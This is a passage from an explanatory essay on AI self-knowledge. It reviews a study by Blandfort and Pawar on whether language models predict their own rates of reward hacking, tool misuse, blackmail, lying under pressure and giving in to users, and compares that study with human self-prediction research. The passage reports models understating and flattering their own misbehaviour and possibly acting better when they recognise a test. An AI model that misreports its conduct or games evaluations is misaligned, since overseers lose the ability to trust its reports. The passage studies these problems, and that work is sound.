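Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling, c, is the highest correlation that the noisy measurements allow, and dividing r_pool by c corrects for that noise. Squaring the result gives the share of reliable variation that the other models' behaviour accounts for, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the model-specific share. With r_pool = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the ratio is about 0.67, its square is about 0.44, and the model-specific share is about 0.56.

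The next table compares this share with the accuracy of predictions made from the exact items, for the six tests with a published estimate.

| Test | Model-specific share | Model asked about itself | Asked about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Misuse of tools | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 |
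| Passing an airline customer to a human | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| Discrimination | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| Breaking airline policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 |

A self-model could add almost nothing on factual knowledge and reward hacking, so its failure to add anything there means little. The other four tests are more informative. About three quarters of the reliable variation in discrimination was model-specific, yet asking about the model itself gave no advantage over asking about AI in general.

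Questions about the model itself did better in the airline tests, beating the generic ones by 0.20 in both. But other models' answers about themselves did just as well or better, so we can't attribute the advantage to self-knowledge. Each airline test also had only seven situations, few enough that a correlation between unrelated numbers would typically differ from zero by about 0.4 by chance. Averaging over models reduces this error less than it otherwise would because they all faced the same seven situations.

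The model-specific share is an upper limit on what a model could report about itself, because some of that variation may be a stable quirk that the model cannot report. The estimate also depends on which other models are in the pool, since a model would look less unusual if several of them were closely related to it.

Self-predictions contained a little information that the other models' behaviour did not. After the researchers controlled for the other models' average rates, predictions from the exact items still correlated with the model's own behaviour at +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20). The correlation was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and test, and most of it came from the tests of discrimination (+0.15) and giving in to objections (+0.21). Plain self-reports added no detectable information.

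This +0.12 is the study's most favourable result for self-knowledge, but it could have another source. A model might notice that a question is hard, or that an objection sounds persuasive, when the pool's average doesn't reflect this. That would help it predict any model's behaviour. Since the generic question did as well overall, much of the +0.12 may come from reading the items carefully.

### Do more capable models know themselves better?

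More capable models did not clearly do better than smaller ones on the four tests of short text answers, which covered discrimination, factual knowledge, giving in and reward hacking. Their plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so the data are compatible with a slight decline, no change or a worthwhile improvement. With the exact items, the more capable models averaged +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32.

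Across all twelve entries, those ranked higher for accuracy on factual questions tended to give better plain self-reports. The correlation of +0.48 suggests there might be an effect, but with only twelve entries, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in eight. There was no such pattern for predictions from the exact items (+0.04).

Where performance improved, it also improved for questions about AI in general. When DeepSeek V4 Pro could reason in writing, its score for predictions about itself rose from +0.15 to +0.28, and its score for predictions about AI in general rose almost as much, from +0.17 to +0.27. Reasoning seems to have helped it work out what an AI system would do with each item.

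The comparison also leaves out some of the cases in which capable models behaved best. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the test of blackmail and similar acts. A prediction of "never" would have been exactly right, but correlation can't measure its accuracy when the behaviour doesn't vary. The researchers dropped nine combinations of model and test for this reason, and another six because the measured rates were too noisy.

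### Limits of the negative result

The study is a preprint, and each of its tests contains only 7 to 33 situations. The researchers calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the 93 remaining combinations of model and test as if they were independent. But three models appear twice and all the models face the same situations, so the intervals probably understate the true uncertainty.

The four tests that required a model to act as an agent, by using tools or handling a long task, were particularly hard to predict. When given the "exact items", the model saw only the opening of the task, not how the user would push back or what would happen after its first steps. A poor prediction on these tests could come from failing to foresee the conversation rather than from a faulty self-model. The main evidence against self-knowledge therefore comes from the tests with short questions that the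 model could see in full.

A model may also recognise a well-known test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Its account of how it usually acts could then be accurate for ordinary use but look wrong in the study. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect this.

Of the thirteen predictions they made before scoring the final test, nine held, one held partly and three failed. They had expected the small advantage of a model's answers about itself to be concentrated in factual knowledge and misuse, as in the tuning data, but in the final test it was +0.03 for factual knowledge and −0.11 for misuse. They had also expected that watching the model would be more useful if the writer of the new situations saw the real items, but it was not. They had hoped to rule out a meaningful advantage for more capable models, but the interval was too wide.

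These failures do not all count against the main conclusion, since the disappearance of the two areas of apparent self-knowledge supports it. The result for more capable models leaves open whether self-reports improve with capability, so the study does not show that future models will describe themselves just as poorly.

### How both results can hold

A model could pass Betley's test, which measures whether it can identify the general direction of a tendency, and fail Blandfort and Pawar's, which measures whether it can predict how the tendency varies across situations. Suppose fine-tuning leads a model to gamble in 95% of cases when the stakes are small and 70% when they are large. It would be correct to describe itself as risk-seeking. But if it predicts 90% for both, it has not shown that it can predict when it is more likely to gamble, and it scores zero on the second test, as any constant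 prediction does.

The trained tendencies were also stronger and more unusual. An assistant that writes insecure code differs sharply from a typical one, so a generic answer about AI assistants would be wrong about it. Ordinary tendencies are often similar across models, so a generic answer can be right. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models differed widely in the discrimination and airline tests and still showed no clear self-knowledge.

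The steering-vector results suggest a further reason. A constant push towards risk is present at every step of a model's processing, including when it answers a question about itself, so it can influence the answer directly. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single step represents an ordinary rate across many situations, such as how often the model gives in on law questions compared with physics questions, because that rate exists only as a pattern in its responses. They offer this as an interpretation and have not tested it inside a model. If they are right, a model can report a strong trained push much as a person reports a current mood, but to report its rate of giving in it has to describe a disposition it has never observed.

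Researchers could combine the two designs by training a model to gamble with money but be cautious about health, without describing either tendency. They could then ask how often it, and AI systems in general, would take the risky option in many situations of both kinds. If its answers about itself followed the new pattern and its answers about AI systems in general did not, the training would have given it an accurate picture of its own tendencies. If both sets of answers followed the pattern, the training would only have changed its idea of how AI systems behave.

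## How to tell self-ignorance from misreporting

If a language model's answers about itself describe other models equally well, it may lack better information about itself, or it may have that information and give a standard answer anyway. People's forecasts are ambiguous in the same way. The Cornell students who said they would buy a daffodil may have believed it, or they may have wanted to sound generous.

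Researchers can try to separate self-ignorance from misreporting by giving people more reason to answer honestly or less reason to lie. Suppose the accountant was misreporting when she told her friend that she would report the fraud. She should become more honest if she thinks a machine will catch her lying, if nobody can trace the answer to her, or if an accurate forecast earns her money. If she believed what she said, her forecast should stay much the same. A self-deceiver would probably stick to her forecast too, because she believes her own account when she gives it. These methods are therefore better at detecting conscious misreporting than at showing that a mistake is innocent.

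### A fake lie detector

In the *bogus pipeline*, researchers attach participants to a machine and falsely convince them that it can detect whether their answers are true. People who believe this have little reason to lie. *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that the procedure reliably changed people's answers, as we would expect if they were trying less hard to look good. The effect was larger when participants had to guess what the machine would show.

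An unflattering answer isn't always more accurate. Someone who is unsure whether she is prejudiced may confess to a little prejudice when attached to a supposed lie detector, in case it finds some. Smoking is a better test because a chemical marker can show who smokes. *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity of Self-Reported Cigarette Smoking* (Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley) combined smoking studies that used such a machine, and found that more people said they smoked frequently when attached to it than when they only answered questions.

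Smokers know that they smoke, so this result shows that people hide facts they know. It doesn't show how much of the error in a forecast comes from concealment. To find out, researchers could attach half of a class to the machine before asking about the daffodil sale. If the share who expected to buy a flower fell from 83% to about 43%, the share who said they had bought one, most of the error would have been misreporting. If it stayed near 83%, the students probably believed their forecasts.

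### Answers that nobody can trace

A promise of anonymity is simpler than a fake machine, but participants may not trust it, and an experimenter's presence may keep them guarded anyway. A *list experiment* gives them stronger protection, because even the researcher can't tell what any one person has admitted. Half the participants see a list of harmless statements and say only *how many* are true of them. The other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added. Then

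share who accept the sensitive statement = average count with it − average count without it.

Suppose accountants who see four harmless statements report that 2.0 are true of them on average, and those who also see "I have kept quiet about a colleague's fraud" report 2.3. The difference means that about 30% have kept quiet, though no individual has had to admit it. Social scientists have used the method to study racial prejudice, wartime sexual violence and support for foreign forces.

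The calculation works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. It also shows only what people believe about themselves. An accountant who wrongly thinks she would report fraud will leave "I would keep quiet" out of her count, however well the list hides her answer.

### Paying for accuracy

In *Is optimism real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) offered American football fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Some predicted a game involving their favourite team, and others a game between two teams they had no feelings about. Even when offered $50, fans of a team were much more likely to pick it than neutral participants were, which suggests that their optimism was at least partly sincere.

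A $50 prize gives a fan less than $50 of incentive to name the team she thinks will win. If she privately gives her team a 40% chance, naming the opponent raises her chance of winning the money by 20 points, which is worth $10 on average. Some fans might give up $10 out of loyalty. But with the $5 prize, loyalty would have cost only $1, so if loyalty were the main reason fans picked their own team, the larger prize should have made a visible difference.

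Massey and colleagues (2011) report that fans' forecasts also stayed too optimistic through the 2008 season, despite rewards for accuracy and plenty of feedback. The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks. A fan who was only pretending to be optimistic would have given up potential rewards every week.

These people were predicting what their teams would do, and nobody thinks worse of a fan for backing her own side. People might conceal more when forecasting their own honesty. Payment is also harder to interpret when it improves accuracy than when it doesn't, because paid forecasters may have stopped misreporting, or they may have thought harder and remembered how other people behave. A similar problem arises when people expect to do the task they are making predictions about. They sometimes predict their performance accurately in that case, but too optimistically when the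 task is hypothetical. Expecting to do the task makes boasting riskier, but it also makes the task easier to picture.

### Asking a model about itself or about AI in general

Researchers can't offer a language model $50, and it isn't clear what fear of detection would mean for one. But training may have taught models to avoid incriminating themselves, and researchers can ask questions that don't require them to. The generic-subject question is one example, since a model can say that AI systems in general give in to pressure without admitting anything about itself.

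Blandfort and Pawar compared the two questions on the six tests where a high rate is harmful. When they gave models only a description of the situation, naming the model as the subject lowered the predicted rate by 15 percentage points (interval 11 to 19). When they showed models the exact test items, the difference was 9 points (interval 7 to 12). They added this comparison after scoring the final test, so they treat it as descriptive.

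The table shows signed bias in percentage points for the questions that used only descriptions.

| Test | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to objections | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Misuse of tools | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 | −17 | −17 |
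| Factual knowledge | −8 | −15 | +7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

Naming the model *raised the prediction* on factual knowledge, where a high rate reflects well on a model. The change therefore flattered the model and did not reflect a general preference for low numbers.

A model's answer about itself can be both more flattering and more accurate than its answer about AI in general. On reward hacking, which has the largest difference in the table, the models' answers about themselves were almost right on average, while their answers about AI in general were 31 points too high. Without the reward hacking test, the average difference on the harmful acts is about 11 points.

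Models understated their own rate of tool misuse by 42 points, but they also understated the rate for AI in general by 35, so most of the error has nothing to do with how a model presents itself. A wish to look good, or a trained habit with the same effect, could account for the other 6 or 7 points.

### A list experiment on a model's own conduct

Blandfort and Pawar also ran a list experiment, in which a model said only how many of the listed acts it would do. They used the six smaller models and four of the tests, with 100 runs for each situation. The rates they estimated from the counts had an average correlation of +0.00 with the models' behaviour (interval −0.09 to +0.10). If the models had known where they were more likely to misbehave and avoided saying so directly, these rates should have correlated at least weakly with their behaviour.

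List experiments can change what models appear to endorse. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 a list of two true and two false statements about science and arithmetic. In some runs he added a statement that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". The models reported how many statements they agreed with, 100 times for each list.

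Claude answered no to all four statements when asked directly, and Gemini answered yes only to surveillance. In the list experiment, both models' counts rose when any of the four was added. GPT-5 accepted only surveillance by either method. Adding "The Sun rises in the West" didn't raise any model's count, so the models weren't just giving higher numbers for longer lists.

This looks like concealment in two of the three models, but the yes-or-no question may have created part of the difference. When Chupilkin let models rate their agreement from 0 to 100, they partly agreed with more of the statements, though only Gemini and GPT-5 went above 50, and only for surveillance. A model that partly agrees that torture can sometimes be justified may answer "no" when it has to choose, yet still count the statement in some runs. The control statement was also plainly false. A disputed but harmless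 statement would have been a better check, because models may sometimes count any debatable statement.

The two experiments also measured different things. Chupilkin asked about opinions and tested whether the average count went up, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about conduct and tested whether the counts were higher in the situations where the model misbehaved more. A model needs no record of its own behaviour to agree that surveillance can be justified. It does need information about itself to say where it is likely to break a rule, and deniability can't bring out that information if the model doesn't have it.

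### Other ways to make an admission easier

Models maintained their denials when the researchers told them their answers were anonymous or put the question in the third person. The researchers also asked models to say how they would actually act, "not what you think I might want to hear". They kept this request wherever it had helped on the tuning data, but plain self-reports still predicted almost nothing.

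Two formats worked, each for only one model. One was *randomised response*, which gives a respondent an excuse for an incriminating answer. For example, a person might privately toss a coin and say "yes" on heads whatever the truth is. On the test of giving in to objections, this produced a correlation of +0.47 for one model, after the researchers used other subjects to work out whether its high answers meant high or low rates. The useful signal came from how often the model used the excuse, not from franker estimates.

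The other wording used slang and included a remark that models do this all the time. Llama 4 Maverick had predicted that it would never misuse a tool in any of 23 situations. With the new wording, it predicted a rate above zero in nine of them, and its predictions correlated with its behaviour at about +0.47. The other models responded to the same wording with flat denial or noise. In general, the harder the researchers pushed models to give answers above zero, the less those answers correlated with behaviour.

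Llama 4 Maverick's result is the best sign of suppression in these experiments, because a change of tone brought out information that the formal question had not. But the researchers tried many wordings on several models, so one success is weak evidence about models in general.

### Calling the behaviour wrong

The opposite test makes an admission harder. Blandfort and Pawar added an explanation of how each test worked, without showing any items. For reward hacking, the explanation described the behaviour as picking the wrong answer for points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average predicted rate fell from 0.75 to 0.00, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 0.44 to 0.08. On tool misuse, five of the six smaller models predicted exactly zero in every situation, even after reading a full account of how the pressure would build up.

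Explaining the test gave the models more information, which should have helped a sincere predictor or at least done no harm. Instead, their predictions on reward hacking became slightly less accurate. The explanation helped only on factual knowledge, where there was nothing shameful to admit. This pattern fits a trained habit of denying whatever the question makes sound bad.

This result doesn't require a hidden estimate, however. The accountant could sincerely say yes when asked whether she would let a small matter between colleagues drop, and no when asked whether she would cover up a fraud. Her self-model includes "I don't cover up fraud", but only the second question brings it to mind. Gemini may likewise have read the vaguer question as being about scoring well. The test shows that wording affects the answer, but not that the model had a better answer available.

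### Was there anything to suppress?

These results can still be read in two ways. One is suppression, in which models hold back what they have learned about themselves. This would explain why they give lower rates when a question names them. They also denied any misuse of tools when asked directly, but gave partly informative answers (+0.21) when they only had to say which of two situations would make them more likely to act.

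If the ignorance reading is right, the models had little self-knowledge to withhold. The question about AI in general did slightly better on the same test (+0.26), so whatever direct questions suppressed was mostly knowledge of AI systems in general. If models were hiding knowledge of their *own* tendencies, some deniable format should have recovered more of it than the question about AI in general did.

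Both readings can be partly right. A model may be able to estimate fairly well how often AI systems misuse tools but not how it differs from them, and training may have made it reluctant to apply the general rate to itself. Whether that counts as misreporting depends on whether the model has any reason to think it is an exception. The Cornell students also knew roughly how many people buy daffodils but didn't use this when predicting their own behaviour, and many of them were probably sincere.

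Neither self-ignorance nor misreporting neatly explains another result of the misuse test. The six smaller models gave the same flat denial about every other model the researchers named, but not about AI systems in general. A model trying to protect its own reputation would have had no reason to deny the same thing about its competitors. The denials look more like a learned reply to any question about whether a particular assistant would do something forbidden.

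Blandfort and Pawar concede that their tests can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting. A model that misreported consistently in every format would produce the same answers as one that never had the information.

### When "I would not" is a commitment

"I would not" may also express a decision rather than a forecast, in which case it is neither a mistaken forecast nor an insincere one. The philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes between deciding what to do and predicting what one will do. When a friend asks the accountant what she would do about a fraud, she normally answers by considering what she has reason to do, not by checking how often she has spoken out before. "I will report him" then expresses a decision. If she later keeps quiet, she has failed to carry out that decision, which is a different fault from predicting badly.

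The obvious objection is that she should still take evidence into account when she makes a commitment. If she has kept quiet on every previous occasion, her friend may fairly ask why this time will be different. He may also be relying on her answer, for instance to decide whether the firm needs someone else to check expense claims, and a sincere decision is no use to him if she is unlikely to carry it out.

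A defender of Moran can reply that her record doesn't settle the matter, because she can still choose, and forecasting her own silence would be a way of avoiding that choice. This is a good reply to someone who says that she should just predict her own failure. But her record is still relevant, because it shows what a serious decision would have to include. Knowing that she avoids confrontation, she could decide to use an anonymous channel.

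The language models' answers about themselves resembled commitments in some ways. In a version of the experiment that changed only the subject of the final question, 72% of the six smaller models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI in general. When shown the exact items, a model gave zero for itself and a higher number for AI in general on 27% of items, and did the reverse on 3%. Blandfort and Pawar describe the zeros as policy answers. A model tended to state a rule when asked what it *would* do, but estimated a frequency when asked about AI in general.

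The denials about other named models count against this reading, since nobody can make a commitment on someone else's behalf. The researchers also asked explicitly for a number of cases out of 100, which is a more natural way to ask for an estimate than for a promise.

A model's commitment is also less likely to affect what it does, because the model can't remember it in a new conversation. "I would not" can guide its behaviour there only if training has already taught the model the same rule. Otherwise the statement is closer to an endorsement ("an assistant should not do this"), which may be sincere but is little evidence of how often the model will do it.

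Researchers could check how models interpret a question about their future behaviour by asking them separately what they should do, what they intend to do and how often they expect to fail. If a model rules out an act but expects to do it in a third of cases, its original answer of "0%" was probably a commitment. If it expects never to do it, it has made a forecast that its behaviour can prove wrong.

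### Eight places where a self-prediction can fail

Blandfort and Pawar identify eight points between the researcher's question and the final score at which a self-prediction can go wrong. The table applies them to Llama-3.3-70B's prediction that it would give up a correct answer in 0% of cases.

| Link | How it could explain Llama's false "0%" |
|---|---|
| Shared assumptions | The model that answered was not set up like the model that acted, or answering changed how it acted. |
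| Writing the question | The description left out something important, such as how firmly the user objects. |
| Understanding the question | Llama pictured a milder objection, or took the question to be about policy. |
| Finding information about itself | Llama had no information about its own rate and relied on a general picture of AI assistants. |
| Giving the answer | Llama had a higher estimate but answered "0%". |
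| Turning the answer into a prediction | The researchers treated a statement of principle as a forecast. |
| Acting | Something about the test, such as Llama recognising it, made Llama behave unusually. |
| Scoring the behaviour | With at most 20 questions per subject, chance distorted the measured rates. |

They argue that the list of links is complete because the prediction and the behaviour share only the model's underlying tendency, and every step from that tendency to either result is on the list. The ways each link can fail are open-ended, and several can fail at once. When they compared their account with research on how people answer surveys, they found one kind of failure they had missed, in which a respondent finds the right information but weighs it badly.

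Some of the links can explain little of Llama's error. The researchers measured its behaviour in separate conversations, so answering could not have changed how it acted. Chance can blur the differences between subjects, but it can't make a model that never gives in appear to give in. An incomplete description doesn't explain much either, since Llama predicted its behaviour poorly even when it saw the exact questions and objections.

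A model is self-ignorant if it doesn't find accurate information about itself, and it misreports if it finds that information but doesn't give it. For Llama, the evidence favours self-ignorance. In Blandfort and Pawar's example, it also answered 0% when asked about a capable AI assistant, so it wasn't making an exception for itself. With informal and slang wordings, it sometimes answered above zero, but these answers didn't follow its actual rates (the correlations were between −0.22 and −0.02), so they showed no better self-model.

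Llama could still have had information that none of these wordings elicited. Blandfort and Pawar suggest looking for it in an openly available model by training a simple classifier to estimate the model's own rates from its internal activity as it answers. If the classifier could recover how often Llama gives in on law compared with physics while Llama was answering "0%" for both, the information would be present in the model but missing from its answer. If it couldn't, ignorance would become more likely, although a classifier can also miss information that is there.

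## Whether correcting the self-model closes the gap

If a wrong self-model helps cause a value–behaviour gap, correcting it should narrow the gap. An accountant who learned that she keeps quiet about misconduct might qualify the values she professes, or she might report the next fraud. Either change would narrow the gap, but a firm that wants to hear about fraud benefits mainly from the second.

People can become better at predicting their own behaviour without acting more in line with their professed values. For example, FeldmanHall's more detailed scenarios brought people's imagined choices closer to the real ones but didn't make anyone's real choices kinder.

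### Forecasts that partly come true

In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), the psychologist Steven Sherman found that wrongly predicting one's own behaviour can change it. In one experiment, a caller asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 48% predicted that they would. When the charity called them with the real request a few days later, about 31% agreed, compared with about 4% of residents who had not made a prediction.

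The forecasts were 44 points too high, judging by how the other residents behaved. That gap shrank by about 27 points because people moved towards what they had predicted, without anyone correcting their self-models. If the first caller had told them that only 4 people in 100 say yes, more of them might have predicted a refusal and then refused.

Forecasting can also make people less obliging. In another of Sherman's experiments, students overestimated how often they would refuse to write an essay against their own views, but those who made this prediction refused more often than students who had not. Similarly, official voter rolls showed that students who predicted over the telephone that they would vote in the next few days were more likely to do so than students nobody had asked.

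Psychologists call this the *question–behaviour effect*, and most later estimates are much smaller than Sherman's. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If 50 in 100 people would otherwise do something, an effect of that size would raise the number to about 60. They found little support for four proposed explanations, including mental rehearsal of the act and discomfort at contradicting one's own answer.

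In *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.14 across 96 studies, which means about 56 people in 100 would perform a behaviour instead of 50. The effect's size also varied with the studies' risk of bias. A review of health behaviour found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. Some studies in that review gave participants other help besides the questionnaire, so the effect of the questions alone may be smaller still.

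Commitment seems a natural explanation for Sherman's results, but the cause remains uncertain. Correcting a self-model is an unlikely explanation, because asking people to predict their behaviour gives them no new information about themselves. In Sherman's charity experiment, people's overly flattering predictions probably improved their behaviour more than accurate predictions would have.

### Reminding people of their lapses

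*Hypocrisy induction* comes closer to correcting a self-model. Researchers have people publicly advocate a value, then remind them of times they failed to live up to it. *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992) describes a field experiment at a campus recreation centre that tested these steps separately and together. The researchers reminded some people that they had wasted water in the shower, asked some to publicly urge others to take shorter showers, and did both with a third group. They expected the third group to feel hypocritical.

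Jeff Stone and colleagues used the same design in *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994). Some students recorded a speech urging younger people to use condoms, some recalled occasions when they had not used one, and some did both. A fourth group only received information about the risks. All 72 students could then buy condoms cheaply.

| | Recalled own lapses | Did not recall own lapses |
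|---|---|---|
| Recorded a speech | 83% bought condoms | 33% bought condoms |
| Did not record a speech | 50% bought condoms | 44% bought condoms |

Recalling past lapses is the part of the procedure that could correct a self-model. On its own, it raised the share of students who bought condoms from 44% to 50%, a difference of about one student in groups of this size. It had a much larger effect when combined with the speech. The usual explanation is that students who had just told others to use condoms felt uncomfortable when reminded that they hadn't done so themselves, and buying some was an easy way to feel better.

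The procedure can also change what people say about themselves. Aronson, Fried and Stone (1991), in *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms*, reported less denial and a stronger intention to use condoms. Less denial suggests a more accurate self-description, but people who intend to use condoms may not use them.

Someone who feels hypocritical could also escape the feeling by giving up the value, but Trott (2015), in *The Gender Dimension of Condom Use*, says that people mainly change their behaviour instead. That makes sense after a public speech, since withdrawing advice one has just given is embarrassing. If the accountant had just given new staff a talk on reporting fraud, she might find it easier to speak up than to decide that honesty had never mattered so much to her. She could more easily decide that if she had only read a list of her past silences.

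### Teaching people what people do

Using both correlational and experimental methods, Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found that people could forecast their own behaviour better when they attended to their *personal base rate*, meaning how often they had acted in a given way before. This corrects the self-model directly and improves the forecast, but the behaviour may not change, since the accountant could use her record to predict her silence and still keep quiet.

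Experience alone often fails to provide this correction. People keep mispredicting their feelings despite many chances to learn, perhaps partly because they remember past feelings as closer to their predictions than they were. A written record of those feelings would avoid this memory error.

In *Increasing Helping Rates Through Information Dissemination* (1978), Arthur Beaman and colleagues tested whether information could change behaviour. Some students attended a lecture about research on why people help less when others are present. Two weeks later, each student came across someone who seemed to need help, while another person nearby ignored the victim. About 43% of the students who had heard the lecture helped, compared with 25% of those who hadn't.

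Of the experiments on people described here, this one gives the best reason to think that accurate information about behaviour can improve conduct. The students had made no promise, and nobody had reminded them of their failings. But the lecture was about people in general, and the Cornell students who predicted each other's generosity show that people can know such facts without applying them to themselves. The lecture may have taught students only that a bystander's calm doesn't mean nothing is wrong, a lesson they could use without believing that they themselves would walk past. Beaman's team would have had to ask students to predict their own behaviour before and after the lecture to find out whether it also corrected their self-models.

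The result also suggests that learning an accurate forecast of one's own behaviour can make it inaccurate. A student who learned that people like her help 25% of the time might have adopted that figure as her forecast. If learning it raised the rate to 43%, her forecast would then have been too low.

### Training a model to predict single answers

Researchers can try to give a language model a more accurate self-model by fine-tuning it on records of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with two kinds of question.

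The first kind followed Binder's original test of single answers. The researchers built about 30,000 items, taking the correct answers from the model's own outputs, and fine-tuned four models on them. They then tested each model on kinds of behaviour left out of the training. They also asked each model about its tendencies in several of their behavioural tests and correlated these self-reports with the measured rates.

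| Model | Correct predictions of single answers, before → after | Score for always guessing the commonest answer | Self-reported tendencies and behaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

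Training clearly improved the models' predictions of single answers. Llama went from barely beating a constant guess to beating it by 30 points. But its description of its tendencies hardly changed, and its predictions from exact test items improved only from +0.45 to +0.50. Weak training probably doesn't explain this, given how much the models improved on single answers. A user who saw Llama correctly predict its next reply would still have no reason to trust its description of how often it gives in to pressure.

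### Training a model on its own rates

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on rates. They used yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, none of which overlapped with their nine behavioural tests. Answering "yes" affirms the behaviour in some questions, while answering "no" affirms it in others. A model that tends to say yes will affirm the behaviour more often in the first group. The researchers measured this yes-bias as the difference between the two rates of affirmation. They chose it because it varies widely between models, so general knowledge of AI systems would be little help in predicting it.

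Researchers trained a model to predict, from several example questions of one kind, how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct number was its own measured rate. They then tested it on 40 categories it had not seen in training and measured its behaviour again.

The table shows how its predictions correlated with its yes-bias, and how far the bias itself had moved.

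| Model | Before training | After training, compared with new behaviour | After training, compared with old behaviour | Change in yes-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

All three models predicted their current behaviour better after training. But Qwen's predictions fitted its *old* behaviour better than its new behaviour, because it had learned the old rates and then changed. Gemma and DeepSeek changed less, so their predictions fitted their old and new behaviour about equally well. DeepSeek changed least but predicted itself less accurately than the other two, so a stable model can still have a poor self-model.

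Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed most, by 27 points, but the paper's table and text conflict on how well it then predicted itself. In the table, its self-predictions have a correlation of +0.93 with its new behaviour and +0.74 with its old behaviour. According to the text, Llama still partly describes its old behaviour, and a small sample probably lowered the correlation with its new behaviour. Both statements would make sense if the two numbers were swapped in the table. Either way, Llama predicted itself better than before training, when the correlation was +0.46, but the figures can't show how well its self-predictions reflected the change.

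These gains were narrow. The clearest sign of wider self-knowledge was on the discrimination test, where the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. Part of this rise occurred because fine-tuning had made Gemma behave more like other models. A prediction based only on those models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12. Subtracting this improvement leaves a gain of 0.29 for Gemma, and between 0.065 and 0.135 for the other three models.

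DeepSeek's self-reports about giving in to a user's objections improved from +0.06 to +0.29, while Gemma's fell from −0.11 to −0.34 and Llama's from 0 to −0.24. Predictions from exact items were just as uneven. Gemma's predictions about tool misuse rose from +0.12 to +0.72, while Llama's fell from +0.51 to −0.13.

Blandfort and Pawar think that training on single answers works because the model already computes something about its next answer and only has to learn to report it. If no single step of its processing represents a rate, training can only teach it to associate a kind of question with a number. To check this, they propose asking a model for its overall rate on a set of items, then asking about each item separately and averaging the replies. If the averaged replies were more accurate, the model would have had the necessary information but failed to combine it.

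### A moving target

Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time, and researchers train it to report 80%. If the training also lowers the actual rate to 65%, the model's report will be 15 percentage points too high, even though it was accurate when the researchers collected the data.

If training lowered the rate by 15 points in every category, a correlation would not reveal this error, so researchers also need to measure the signed bias, which would be +15 points.

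The obvious remedy is to measure the model again and repeat the training with the new number. Whether this works depends on how the behaviour responds. Let *B(s)* be how often a model says yes after researchers have trained the original model to report *s*. A stable end point, or fixed point, is a number *s\** for which

B(s\*) = s\*.

A model trained to report *s\** would also behave as it reports, so its report would be true. The next table continues the invented example with two possible responses. In both, training the model to report 80 makes it say yes 65 times, and each round starts from the original model.

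| Round | Case 1: trained to report | Case 1: then says yes | Error | Case 2: trained to report | Case 2: then says yes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 65 | +15 | 80 | 65 | +15 |
| 2 | 65 | 62 | +3 | 65 | 83 | −18 |
| 3 | 62 | 61.4 | +0.6 | 83 | 61.4 | +21.6 |

In the first case, changing the trained number by one point moves behaviour by 0.2 points in the same direction. The errors shrink quickly, and the process settles at about 61. In the second, a one-point change moves behaviour by 1.2 points in the opposite direction. A fixed point still exists, at about 73, but repeated training overshoots it by more each time.

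For a straight-line response like these, repeated rounds converge only if behaviour moves by less than one point for each one-point change in the trained number. Real training would have to meet a similar condition in every category at once, since a change meant for one can affect the others. Measurement noise also moves the numbers from round to round. Blandfort and Pawar report a single round for each model, so their results show that Gemma came close to a fixed point, but not what further rounds would do.

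Sherman's volunteers faced a milder version of the same problem, because their behaviour moved towards their forecasts and made the forecasts less wrong. A model's behaviour may not move in a helpful direction.

### Holding the behaviour still

Researchers can also try to stop the behaviour from moving. They add a penalty to training whenever the new model answers ordinary prompts differently from the old one:

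training loss = error in self-descriptions + λ × difference from the old model's answers.

The number λ sets the weight of the second part. Researchers usually measure the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next fragment of text and grows as the probabilities diverge.

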